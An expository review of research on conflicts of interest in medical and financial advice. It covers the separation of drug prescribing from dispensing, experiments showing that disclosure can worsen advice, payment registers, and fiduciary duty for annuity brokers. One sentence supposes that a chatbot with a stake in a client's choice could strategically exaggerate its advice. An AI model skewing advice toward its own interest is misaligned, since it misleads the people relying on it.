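In July 2000, South Korea barred doctors from dispensing drugs and pharmacists from prescribing them. Doctors held five national strikes over the reform, most of them after it had taken effect. The rule covered nearly the whole country at once, except areas short of clinics or pharmacies, so there was no good comparison region. *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians* (Park and colleagues, 2005) instead compared viral and bacterial illnesses, using 50,999 episodes at 1,372 primary care clinics. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, so a doctor who stops prescribing for profit should cut them mainly for viral illness. The share of patients who received an antibiotic fell from 80.8% to 72.8% for viral illness, but only from 91.6% to 89.7% for bacterial illness.

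This is good evidence that the margin had caused some of the misuse, but nearly three quarters of patients with a virus still received an antibiotic, which suggests that most of the misuse had other causes. The larger fall came later. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics for 72.9% of respiratory infections in 2002 and 42.7% in 2013. By then the government was also reviewing doctors' antibiotic use and publishing the results, so we cannot attribute the whole fall to separation.

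KIHASA, a Korean research institute for health and social policy, reported that drug costs per outpatient rose steadily after the reform, presumably because doctors had turned to more expensive products. *The Effects of Cost Containment and Price Policies on Pharmaceutical Expenditure* reports that drugs' share of national health spending rose from 22% in 1999 to 28.7% in 2006. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show how much of the rise the reform caused. Still, clinics that buy their own stock have a reason to look for cheap suppliers, which doctors who only write prescriptions lack.

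China instead abolished the profit on drugs but left pharmacies inside hospitals. Starting in 2009, the government removed the 15% mark-up first from primary care clinics, then from county hospitals, and by 2017 from all public hospitals. It raised fees for medical services to make up part of the loss, and hospitals may still profit from services such as scans. Evaluations of the county hospitals generally found that drug spending fell and spending on other services rose, leaving total spending roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues saw the same substitution on a small scale in Taiwan.

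### Doctors who overtreat at their own expense

The evidence that fits least well with the case for separating prescribing from selling comes from South Africa, where many private doctors charge a flat fee that includes basic medicines, so every pill they hand over reduces their profit. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022), in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, sent actors to 113 of these doctors in Johannesburg. The actors, in their early twenties, described a textbook case of viral bronchitis, which clears up by itself and needs at most a painkiller or cough remedy. The doctors had agreed to receive actors at some point over six months, but only four later reported suspecting one.

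Of the patients who made no special request, 99% received at least one unnecessary drug, and 71% received an antibiotic. The doctors had paid for these drugs themselves.

Each doctor saw a second actor a week before or after the first. Once the doctor had settled on a treatment, this actor asked for a written prescription to fill at a pharmacy instead of buying the drugs from the doctor. Many doctors agreed, and so had no financial stake in what they chose, which is what separating prescribing from selling is supposed to achieve.

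The value of the drugs rose by 37% because doctors more often named famous brands and expensive manufacturers. The number of drugs and the share of patients on antibiotics did not change. Including pharmacy fees, the patient's total cost rose by 17%. Since some doctors supplied the drugs anyway, the effect on those who switched was probably larger. Whether the patient had insurance made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule one out.

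Lagarde and Blaauw acknowledge other possible explanations for the higher prices. A doctor may have taken the request as a sign that the patient distrusted cheap pills in plastic bags, even though the actor also asked to pay a lower consultation fee. Pharmacies may also not stock the cheapest versions. Neither explanation accounts for the 99% figure, which comes from patients who made no request.

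A doctor who is no longer paid for prescribing may still do it out of habit, or to be safe in case the cough turns out to be something worse. The doctor may also want to satisfy a patient who has paid for a visit, partly because satisfied patients come back. The Johannesburg experiment did not separate these motives, but its results fit well with those from South Korea, where most of the needless antibiotic prescribing continued after the reform.

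The experiment also suggests that, for some purposes, a flat fee may do better than separation. The fee did not stop doctors from giving useless drugs, but it made them give cheap ones. About 80% of patients under the flat fee received something suitable for their symptoms, and the share was not significantly different when the pharmacy supplied the drugs. This is some evidence against the usual worry that flat fees encourage undertreatment, but bronchitis is a weak test because the proper treatment costs very little.

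### What separation requires

Separation works only if the party who makes the diagnosis has no share in the sale. Taiwan's on-site pharmacists did not meet this condition, since the doctor openly paid their salaries and kept the profit. In the United States, the Stark Law of 1989 has a similar gap. It bars doctors from referring publicly insured patients to outside facilities they own, but exempts services inside their own offices. Many practices have since installed their own scanners.

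Whoever makes the diagnosis must also have no side deal with the seller, which is harder to police. Japanese patients who received a written prescription often took it to a pharmacy in front of the clinic, and the doctor often owned that pharmacy or received a rebate from it. Japan outlawed the explicit arrangements in 1996, but Iizuka reports that they seem to have continued for a while. In Taiwan, some doctors set up "gateway" pharmacies in a pharmacist's name. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.6% of clinics used one in 2000. A gateway was defined as a pharmacy that got 70% of its prescriptions from a single clinic, so the estimate would miss a doctor who collected small rebates from several pharmacies.

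The patient also has to be able to take the prescription elsewhere. *Why Do Hospitals and Clinics in Taiwan Not Release Prescriptions?* reports that the authorities relied on doctors to release prescriptions voluntarily, and that doctors were less willing to do so when they stood to lose more profit from drugs.

Even fully separating prescribing from selling creates a problem, because a doctor who gains nothing from the treatment may also have little reason to get the diagnosis right. Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested this separation in a laboratory. When a second doctor had to diagnose and prescribe for free, overtreatment fell, but undertreatment rose and offset part of the gain. When both doctors could set their own prices, their combined fees often exceeded what treatment was worth to the patient, who then stayed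 away.

Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, show how a contract could in principle give the diagnostician a reason to make an effort. They assume that careful diagnosis takes effort nobody else can see, and that only the patient knows whether a cheap treatment worked. Equal margins fail here, because an expert who guesses earns the same margin without that effort. The patient could pay the expert less when the cheap treatment fails, but would then be tempted to call a success a failure. If one expert diagnoses and another treats, the patient can pay a high total price after a failure, with most of it going to the expert who treats and little to the diagnostician. The diagnostician then loses money by being careless, and the patient gains nothing by lying.

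Such a contract needs a diagnosis that one person can make and another can act on. That is easy with pills but much harder when a surgeon has to open the patient up to see what is wrong, and having someone else do the repair would mean a second operation.

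## Disclosing conflicts of interest, from coin-jar experiments to public registers

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier to introduce than removing it, because the advisor keeps the extra income and only has to tell the client about it. South Korea's doctors went on strike when the government took away their profit on drugs. In 2002 the journalist James Surowiecki wrote that disclosure was popular on Wall Street because "it requires no substantive change". American rules require some form of disclosure from auditors, stockbrokers, expert witnesses and drug companies.

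Disclosure protects clients only if they can judge how far the conflict has affected the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no harm. Cain sets out these conditions in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and argues that real situations often fail to meet them. A patient who hears about a surgeon's shares knows only that there may be a bias, whereas the client in the cheap-talk game knows its size.

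### The coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported the best-known test of disclosure. In it, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played advisors or clients and valued six jars of coins, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06.

Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Each advisor then wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each client. The clients saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and wrote down their own guesses. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error.

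In one group, advisors earned money on the same scale as their clients, and the form said so. In the other two groups, advisors earned more the further the client's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Only one of these two groups had forms with a note, in large, bold, underlined type, that the advisor's pay depended on how high the client guessed. All advisors also wrote down a private estimate and could earn up to $2 for its accuracy, which gave the researchers a fair idea of what the advisors believed.

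| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accurate guesses | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
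| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors with a conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when the conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 more when it was disclosed. Clients who knew about the conflict subtracted more from the advice, but not enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the average client's guess by $1.33, so clients removed about two thirds of the extra exaggeration.

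The average guess of $18.14 was close to the jars' average value of $18.16 only because the advisors' exaggeration happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue coins in a jar. Individual clients' guesses were further from the truth, presumably because some clients subtracted far too much and others hardly anything.

The clients' loss of 34 cents a jar (p = 0.052) and the advisors' gain (p = 0.07) both just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both became significant when the researchers recalculated the earnings as if each jar were worth what the unconflicted advisors thought, which removes the effect of the general undervaluing of the jars.

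A second experiment avoided the problem by using houses, which people can value better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same advisor for all four houses, and advisors with a disclosed conflict had to copy out the disclosure by hand. These advisors suggested $255,394 on average, compared with $236,138 from advisors with an undisclosed conflict. This time clients discounted the advice by about $25,600 after a disclosure, significantly more than the $11,200 without one, but they still earned only $0.87 a house, compared with $1.37 when the conflict was undisclosed. Clients with unconflicted advisors earned $1.86. Learning the true price of the previous house before the last two rounds did not noticeably help.

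*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the clients' half of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and advice based on the 2005 averages. Clients' estimates differed from those of unconflicted advisors by $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure, and $6.49 with biased advice and a disclosure. The last group also received the most inflated advice, so the replication confirms that clients cannot undo the exaggeration but does not test whether advisors exaggerate.

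Ignoring the advice would not have helped Robertson's clients either. People who received no advice were off by $11.65 on average, so even a badly biased advisor was much better than none.

### Why clients discount too little

A number that people have just heard affects their judgment even when they know it is worthless, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no measurable difference.

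Clients may also not realize that a conflict can bias an honest advisor without the advisor knowing it. Many people think of a conflict as a temptation to lie, so they see little danger in an advisor who seems honest. Patients in one survey readily accepted that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

Some clients even take the disclosure as a good sign. If a doctor mentions doing research for a drug's maker, the patient may conclude that the doctor is unusually open or knows the drug especially well.

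### Trusting the advice less and following it more

Even a client who correctly discounts conflicted advice may not act on that judgment. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this with members of the public in Pittsburgh. Each client chose between two lotteries, A and B, both played by rolling a die for small prizes. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Clients saw the full list of prizes for both lotteries, so they had all the information they needed to reject bad advice.

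A conflicted advisor got a roll of the die only if the client chose B, and about four in five of these advisors recommended B. When advisors didn't disclose their interest, 42% of clients chose B, compared with 76% when advisors disclosed it in writing and watched the client choose. Yet clients who received a disclosure were less likely to believe the advisor had put the client's interests first, and less pleased with their choice.

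These clients also said they wanted to help the advisor and would have felt uncomfortable refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because people may cross the street to avoid a beggar but give money once asked. The disclosure rule is meant to warn clients, but a client who is told "I get a bonus if you choose this" may hear it as a request.

Further experiments changed who made the disclosure and who could see the client's choice. The prizes differed slightly between experiments, so it is safer to compare results within one experiment than across several.

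| Experiment | Situation | Clients who chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes | Conflict not disclosed | 30% |
| | Advisor discloses | 75% |
| Source of disclosure | Advisor discloses | 75% |
| | Researchers disclose | 53% |
| Shared knowledge | Advisor discloses | 77% |
| | Researchers disclose, and the advisor knows | 60% |
| | Researchers disclose, and the advisor does not know | 43% |
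| Choice in private | Conflict not disclosed | 12% |
| | Advisor discloses | 42% |
| Choice in front of the advisor, then a chance to change it | Conflict not disclosed | 21%, then 21% |
| | Advisor discloses | 71%, then 41% |

Disclosure by a third party clearly put less pressure on clients than disclosure by the advisor. But neither experiment that tested third-party disclosure included a group with no disclosure. After a third party disclosed the conflict, 43% to 60% of clients chose B, which is no lower than the 42% who chose it without any disclosure in the first experiment. Third-party disclosure may therefore avoid the harm of disclosure by the advisor but still not protect clients.

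Privacy helped too, but clients who chose in private were still more than three times as likely to pick the worse lottery if they knew about the conflict. Sah and colleagues attribute this to lingering pressure. Some of the effect may have been kindness, since a client who chose A in private still knew that it would cost the advisor a $5 voucher.

A patient probably feels little duty to raise a surgeon's income, but may fear insulting the surgeon. Turning down an operation normally suggests only caution, but once the surgeon has mentioned a financial interest, it can look like an accusation.

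This fear is separate from the wish to help the adviser. In one experiment, 785 online participants listened to a recorded doctor who recommended either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a distant clinic. If the doctor also disclosed a financial interest, listeners worried more that he would take a refusal as a sign they thought he was biased, but they wanted to help him less. Overall, they said they would be less likely to follow his advice. They worried less when they learned of the interest from a sheet of paper that the receptionist handed over.

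It is easier to imagine rejecting advice than to reject it face to face. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, an interviewer offered 253 passengers either $5 in cash for filling in a survey or a lottery worth $4.72 on average. The lottery was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he recommended it and said he would get a small bonus if they chose it. Passengers who were told about the bonus also reported more worry about seeming to think he was biased, though some may also have wanted to do him a favour.

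### Why advisors exaggerate more

The inflated advice in the coin-jar experiment has two main explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors expect clients to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate, as in the cheap-talk game. The other is moral licensing, in which advisors who would normally feel guilty about misleading people feel less guilty once the client has been warned. Either would make advice worse when the conflict is disclosed, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

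In the lottery experiment, if the client chose B, the advisor could then privately pick either lottery for their own roll. Of the advisors who had disclosed their interest, 62% picked A, the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who had not. It seems that many of the advisors who had not disclosed wanted to keep believing that B was a reasonable choice, and that those who had disclosed no longer needed to. Clients never saw this decision, so it can't have been an attempt to influence them. A repeat with larger prizes found a gap in the same direction, 65% against 44%, but it could be due to chance.

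The distinction matters for advisors who may not feel guilt. Strategic exaggeration requires only that an advisor has an interest in the client's choice and expects the client to discount the advice, so a chatbot could do it too.

### Advisors who can refuse the conflict

In all these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict, but many professionals can avoid theirs. A doctor can decline lunch with a drug company's sales representative, for example.

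*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first confirmed that disclosure backfires when advisors can't avoid a conflict of interest. Advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled. Clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the total number of filled dots to within ten. Advisors earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. On average, advisors overstated the number by 29 when clients didn't know how they were paid and by 92 when clients did. Disclosure lowered clients' average earnings from $1.37 to $0.65, though the difference was not quite significant.

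In the next experiment, advisors could choose to be paid $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high, or $5 if the client was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted arrangement. When they knew that the client would learn of their choice, 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

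In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory, and 23% when it was voluntary. Clients in the voluntary group learned if their advisor had chosen not to disclose, which a well-informed client would take as a bad sign. A voluntary scheme would probably work less well if nobody noticed when advisors didn't disclose.

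In the second experiment, advisors who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. When the researchers asked why, 74% of those who refused gave purely ethical reasons. People may flatter themselves when they explain their choices, but these advisors did give up income.

Advisors who accepted a conflict and had to disclose it overstated the number of dots by 52 on average, compared with 99 for those who accepted one in secret. The disclosure group had only 17 people, so the difference could be chance, but the group showed no sign of the extra exaggeration seen when researchers imposed the conflict. If advisors exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from clients, they should have done so here too, since they had just as much reason to expect it. Moral licensing fits better, because people find it harder to feel excused for a conflict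 they chose.

Disclosure may also work differently on people with a strong professional code. Sunita Sah argued in 2019 that it can remind them that their clients come first, which would make their advice less biased. Most of these experiments used students and passers-by, who had no such code.

### Reputation and punishment

An advisor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be accurate. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added this incentive to the coin-jar experiment. In each round, two advisors estimated the values of two jars, and each client chose an advisor and then a jar. Advisors earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if that client picked jar A. Clients then learned the value of their own jar and the rough value of the other one, and rated their advisor from one to five stars. Later clients saw the advisor's average rating.

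A one-star lead in ratings made an advisor about 32 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The advisors showed no bias toward jar A without disclosure, but with disclosure they valued a jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients who knew of the conflict were also about ten percentage points more likely to choose jar A than uninformed clients with the same pair of estimates, perhaps because they wanted to help the advisor.

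This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears. Only 36 people played advisors, and the bias is no longer significant at the usual level once the analysis allows for each person having made many estimates (p = 0.099). The bias was also small, about 3% of a jar's value. Reputation seems to have been the main thing keeping advisors honest, and disclosure may have made them slightly less so.

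Reputation works less well when clients can't judge what they received. Deck and Tracy mention research which found that some heart surgeons improved their public rankings by operating on healthier patients. Sicker patients then did worse.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested punishment instead. They paired 202 students as financial advisors and investors for a single round. Each investor had $10 and could put any part of it into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor guessed a hidden number between 1 and 100 to within ten, and halved otherwise. The advisor knew the number was between 26 and 50, so honest advice was 38. But the advisor's bonus rose with the investor's guess, if the investor put any money in.

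Some investors could also arrange to have the advisor fined. Those who did paid $1 if they lost money, and the advisor then lost $2.50 if the advice had been more than ten away from the true number. The investor got nothing back.

| Condition | Distance of advice from 38 | Error of investor's guess | Investor's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fine | 20 | 22 | $9.30 |
| No disclosure, fine possible | 20 | 23 | $10.20 |
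| Disclosure, no fine | 15 | 22 | $11.20 |
| Disclosure, fine possible | 10 | 14 | $13.40 |

Unlike in the coin-jar experiment, disclosure alone did not make advisors exaggerate more. One likely reason is that investors could refuse to invest. Among investors who could not fine their advisors, 22% of those who knew about the conflict invested nothing, so their advisors lost the whole bonus. All of those who did not know invested something. Clients in the coin-jar experiment had no such option, so advisors could exaggerate wildly without losing them.

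Disclosure combined with the threat of a fine led to significantly better advice and better guesses than the other conditions. The threat worked even though only 15% of investors in that group chose to impose the fine. At that rate, an advisor who gave bad advice could expect to lose less than 40 cents to the fine, while raising the investor's guess by 20 would have earned the advisor 80 cents. Advisors may have expected investors to be angrier than they were, or simply disliked the thought of being punished.

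The fine was more certain than most real penalties because the researchers knew the true number and compared the advice with it. An advisor who gave bad advice was sure to pay if an investor who lost money had chosen the fine. When a patient may have had an unnecessary filling, nobody has a known correct answer to check the dentist's advice against.

### The American register of payments to doctors

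Deck and Tracy cite a survey by Campbell and colleagues (2007) in which 94% of American doctors reported some financial relationship with the drug industry. In the same survey, 83% had received gifts such as meals, and 28% had been paid for speaking or research.

Several states passed disclosure laws, and in 2010 Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2014 the federal government has published the reports in an online register called Open Payments, where anyone can look up a doctor by name and see which companies paid, how much, and for what.

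The register avoids some of the problems found in the experiments. A third party provides the information and patients read it in private, so they need not worry about disappointing or insulting the doctor. Doctors can also refuse most of these payments, as the advisors in *Nothing to Declare* could, so one would expect many to stop accepting them.

The evidence on payments is mixed. According to research that Deck and Tracy summarise, the federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, they fell for doctors who had been taking less than $100 and rose for those who had been taking more. This is roughly what would happen if publicity embarrassed doctors with little to lose by refusing, and companies then spent the money on those who were still willing. Publicity seems to have least deterred the doctors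 with the largest conflicts, whose advice patients have most reason to worry about.

Guo and Sriram (2017), whom Deck and Tracy cite, found that Massachusetts's disclosure law did reduce prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both branded and generic drugs, so doctors were not just switching to cheaper versions. It is less clear whether patients benefited, because a doctor who becomes more cautious about prescribing may leave out some drugs that patients need, such as statins to prevent heart attacks.

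Disclosure has had little effect on patients themselves. In surveys, most say they would want to know if their doctor had accepted a gift worth more than $100, and most say it would undermine their trust. Rose and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomized experiment by telling some patients about their doctors' financial relationships with industry. Deck and Tracy report that these patients became more aware of the relationships but were no less likely to keep their appointments and expressed no less trust and confidence in their doctors.

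That result should reassure doctors who fear that disclosure will drive patients away, but it also means disclosure gave patients little protection. It is hard to say what the patients should have done, because someone who learns that a cardiologist received $2,000 from a drug company does not know whether the money changed any prescription, or whether the next cardiologist is better. If the register does any good, it is probably by leading some doctors to refuse payments so that they don't appear in it, and by letting journalists, employers and researchers compare thousands of entries.

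### Clients who can act on a disclosure

Disclosure is most useful to clients who can consult another advisor. In Robertson's experiments, it improved clients' estimates when an unbiased advisor was also available. However, the clients were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so telling clients that they are free to seek it may not be enough.

Disclosure can also help when the advisor knows little more than the client does. Robertson gives the example of stockbrokers, whose recommendations rarely beat a random choice of shares. An investor who ignores a broker's advice after hearing about the commission loses almost nothing, while a patient with chest pain who ignores a doctor's advice after hearing about a conflict may be seriously harmed. Robertson's results suggest that disclosure can hurt clients when a conflicted advisor's advice is sound, presumably because they discount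 it anyway.

Experience also helps. Cain expects disclosure to work for institutional investors, seasoned lawyers and managers in government agencies, who see the same kinds of conflict often enough to learn how much to discount the advice. Most people buy only a few houses in their lives and rarely find out what a better advisor would have told them, so they have little chance to learn this.

Disclosure works worst when the advisor can't avoid the conflict and discloses it in person to an inexperienced client who has no other source of advice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders often paid American mortgage brokers the most for steering borrowers into the riskiest loans. A borrower whose broker disclosed this in person would have had good reason to distrust the recommendation, but would still have needed a mortgage and had no better idea which one to choose.

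## Retirement advisers in the United States and the duty of loyalty

A fiduciary duty requires advisors to deal with their own conflicts of interest, which disclosure leaves to the client. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) describes two obligations. The duty of care requires the advisor to make an effort for the client, and the duty of loyalty requires the advisor to put aside any opportunity for private benefit. An advisor who breaches either may have to compensate the client for any losses.

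American law has long imposed this duty on some people who sell retirement investments but not on others who do similar work. Investment advisers owe their clients loyalty under a federal law of 1940. Brokers do not, because lawmakers originally saw them as carrying out customers' orders. For decades, national rules required only that brokers treat customers fairly and recommend suitable products. Suppose two products both suit a client who is about to retire, but one pays the seller a 7% commission and the other 3%. A broker bound only by the suitability rule may recommend the first for its higher commission, while a fiduciary must recommend whichever is better for the client.

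Nobody checks the recommendation when the client signs. The duty is enforced only afterwards, if a disappointed client complains to a regulator, goes to arbitration or sues. A client can do this without having known about the duty at the time of the sale. This matters because surveys have found that many clients cannot tell which kind of advisor they have and assume that all advisors are fiduciaries. Defending a claim is expensive even for an advisor who wins, so the duty also raises the cost of giving good advice.

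### What brokers earn from annuities

Much of the evidence comes from variable annuities. A client pays money to a life insurer, chooses among the funds it offers, and later draws the money out, often as an income for life. Americans held $2.2 trillion in variable annuities in 2018. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) found yearly charges ranging from 0.25% to 4.20% of the client's account. The insurer pays the broker a commission, on average about 6% of the sum invested. On a $100,000 sale, a broker would earn about $3,000 near the low end of the commission range and $8,000 near the high end.

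A client choosing between two otherwise identical annuities has no reason to prefer the one that pays the broker more. If that one sells better, the likely reason is that brokers recommend it. Egan and colleagues tested this with quarterly sales of 2,199 annuities between 2005 and 2020. They found that sales were 18% higher when the commission was one percentage point higher, and 42% higher when yearly charges were one percentage point lower.

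The charge recurs every year, so counting only one year of it makes the client's saving look like the stronger influence. Over 15 years, with future money discounted at 8% a year, one percentage point of yearly charges is worth 8.56% of the original investment. A saving worth 1% of the investment therefore went with only about 4.9% more sales, compared with 18% for a commission of the same size, which means sales were almost four times as sensitive to the broker's interest as to the client's. The ratio depends on how long clients keep their annuities, and over ten years it would be a little under three.

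High-commission annuities might have attractions that the data do not record, so Egan and colleagues compared different versions of the same annuity. In 2012, for example, the insurer Prudential sold two versions of one product with the same 59 funds and almost the same yearly charge. One paid the broker 5.5% and locked up the client's money for four years, while the other paid 2% and had no lock-up. In the last quarter of the year, the first brought in $3.18 billion and the second $240 million. Commissions also predicted sales in the wider set of such comparisons.

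The commissions matter more because they tended to reward brokers for selling worse annuities. Each additional percentage point of yearly charges went with a commission 1.9 percentage points higher, and annuities with fewer and worse-performing funds also tended to pay brokers more. Brokerage firms whose parent insurers sold more expensive annuities received more complaints about them.

### Brokers on either side of a state border

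Federal law did not make brokers fiduciaries, but courts in some states did. Bhattacharya and colleagues used this difference between states to measure the duty's effects. They obtained the sales records of one of the five largest annuity companies for 2013 to 2015 and kept only counties along borders where the duty applied on one side but not the other. People on the two sides are likely to be similar, and the company offered the same annuities on both.

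The two states might still differ in other ways that affect annuity sales, so the researchers used a control group of sellers registered as both brokers and investment advisors. These sellers owed a federal duty of loyalty in both states, so the state courts' rulings should have made little difference to them. If something else about a state improved the annuities people bought, it should also have improved the annuities the control group sold.

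| | Change in yearly return where brokers have the duty |
|---|---|
| Brokers | +0.20 percentage points |
| Dually registered advisors | −0.06 points |
| Difference, calculated before rounding | +0.25 points |

The result is an increase of 0.25 percentage points on an average return of 2.8%. Over 20 years, $100,000 grows to about $265,300 at 5% a year and about $278,300 at 5.25%, so the client has roughly $12,900 more.

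These returns are estimates, not what clients earned. The researchers calculated each contract's expected return after fees, subtracted the part that compensates for risk, and assumed that clients would make the best use of their options. Many people do not, and some withdraw early and pay a penalty. When the researchers assumed that 1% of clients a year would withdraw during the penalty period, average returns fell by 30 basis points, but the estimated effect of the duty hardly changed, at 23 basis points.

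The gain came from what brokers recommended. Brokers bound by the duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities, which follow a share index up to a limit and protect the client from losses. When they sold variable annuities, they favoured ones with more funds and better-rated ones.

Lawyers might dispute the choice of control group. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 1949 court decision for the view that dually registered advisors cannot choose when to be loyal. But Egan and colleagues report that these advisors "wear two hats" and only have to meet a suitability standard when they sell an annuity as brokers. If that is right, the state rulings may have changed the control group's duties too. One would then expect the group's sales to improve across the border, but they did not. Any improvement would also have made the estimate too low, since the researchers subtract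 it.

Counties where the duty applied had 16% fewer broker firms than counties where it did not, a difference of about half a firm in an average county with three. Small local firms accounted for most of the difference. The number of dually registered firms was about the same in both groups of counties. The total number of firms was 9% lower where the duty applied, but that difference could be due to chance.

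### Better advice or fewer bad advisors

Supporters of the duty think it makes bad advice more expensive to give. Opponents think it mostly makes firms spend more on lawyers, record-keeping and insurance, whatever advice they give. Higher average returns could be consistent with either view, because higher overheads would also raise returns if they happened to drive out the worst firms. A stricter law should improve advice further if the duty makes bad advice more expensive, but if the duty only raises overheads, the next firms to leave might be good ones.

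Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two effects by looking at the best advice instead of the average. Higher overheads can drive firms out of a market, but they give the remaining firms no reason to change their recommendations, and they cannot attract firms that were already unable to make a profit. So if the duty only raised overheads, the best advice where it applies should be no better than the best advice elsewhere. If it penalizes bad advice, existing firms may improve, and good firms that could not compete before may enter.

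The table shows how often sellers recommended annuities whose return was well above the norm for the same border, month and client age.

| Return above the norm by at least | Brokers without the duty | Brokers with the duty | Dually registered, state without the duty | Dually registered, state with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3% of sales | 3.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 2 points | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
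| 3 points | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The share of very good recommendations more than doubled among brokers but changed little in the control group. When bad firms leave, this share can rise slightly because fewer poor sales remain in the total. But even if 16% of sales disappeared and all of them were poor, the 1.3% in the first row would rise only to about 1.5%.

A second, less conclusive test compared the annuities that the same firm sold on each side of a border. If the duty changes advice, the firm should recommend better annuities on the side where it applies. The researchers found no clear difference in returns, though most other features of the annuities were better where the duty applied.

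The researchers estimated the size of each effect with a model in which firms decide whether to enter a county and how good their advice will be. In the model, higher overheads cause most of the departures of firms, but the departures they cause account for only 2% of the improvement in advice. Nearly all the rest comes from the penalty on bad advice. Making the duty three times as strict would improve advice further and reduce broker firms' chance of entering a market by another 7% to 17%.

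The model also suggests that regulators would achieve less by shutting out the worst firms. Firms differ rather little in the average quality of their advice, and much of the bad advice comes from ordinary firms responding to the usual commissions. Removing a few firms would therefore barely change the advice a typical client gets, and it would give the others no new reason to improve.

### The federal rule, 2010 to 2026

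The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) imposes strict duties of prudence and loyalty on fiduciaries of workplace retirement plans. A 1975 Labor Department regulation sets out a five-part test for when giving investment advice makes someone a fiduciary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026), the advisor must give investment advice on a regular basis, under a mutual agreement that the advice will be the primary basis for investment decisions and will reflect the plan's needs. An advisor who fails any part of the test is not a fiduciary.

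The words "regular basis" exclude a common and important kind of advice. People who leave a job or retire often move their savings from the employer's plan into an annuity or an individual account, which is called a rollover. Someone who recommends a rollover once is not advising on a regular basis, even if they earn a commission on the whole sum.

The Labor Department first proposed a broader definition of a fiduciary in 2010 and withdrew it a year later. President Obama announced a new attempt in February 2015, and the department issued the rule in April 2016. Brokers could still take commissions, but only if they met conditions that included accepting a fiduciary duty, disclosing conflicts and adopting policies to reduce them. The rule also exposed firms to class actions. Part of it took effect in June 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018.

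By then the market had changed. Egan and colleagues found that sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while those of the cheapest quarter fell by 9%. This was after Obama's announcement but before the department issued the rule. However, in a survey that the consultancy Deloitte published in March 2016, 78% of brokerage and similar firms were already planning or making changes to prepare for it.

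Brokers also seem to have become more careful in their recommendations. An extra 0.1 percentage points in yearly charges was associated with about 6% fewer sales before 2016 and about 11% fewer afterwards. The change lasted after the court struck down the rule, perhaps because insurers had already redesigned their products and several states were considering their own rules.

This is weaker evidence than the border comparison because the rule was meant to apply nationwide, which left no unaffected region for comparison. Average charges were already falling before 2015. After Egan and colleagues adjust for that trend, the drop is large in 2016 and 2017 but disappears by early 2020. The rule may have sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

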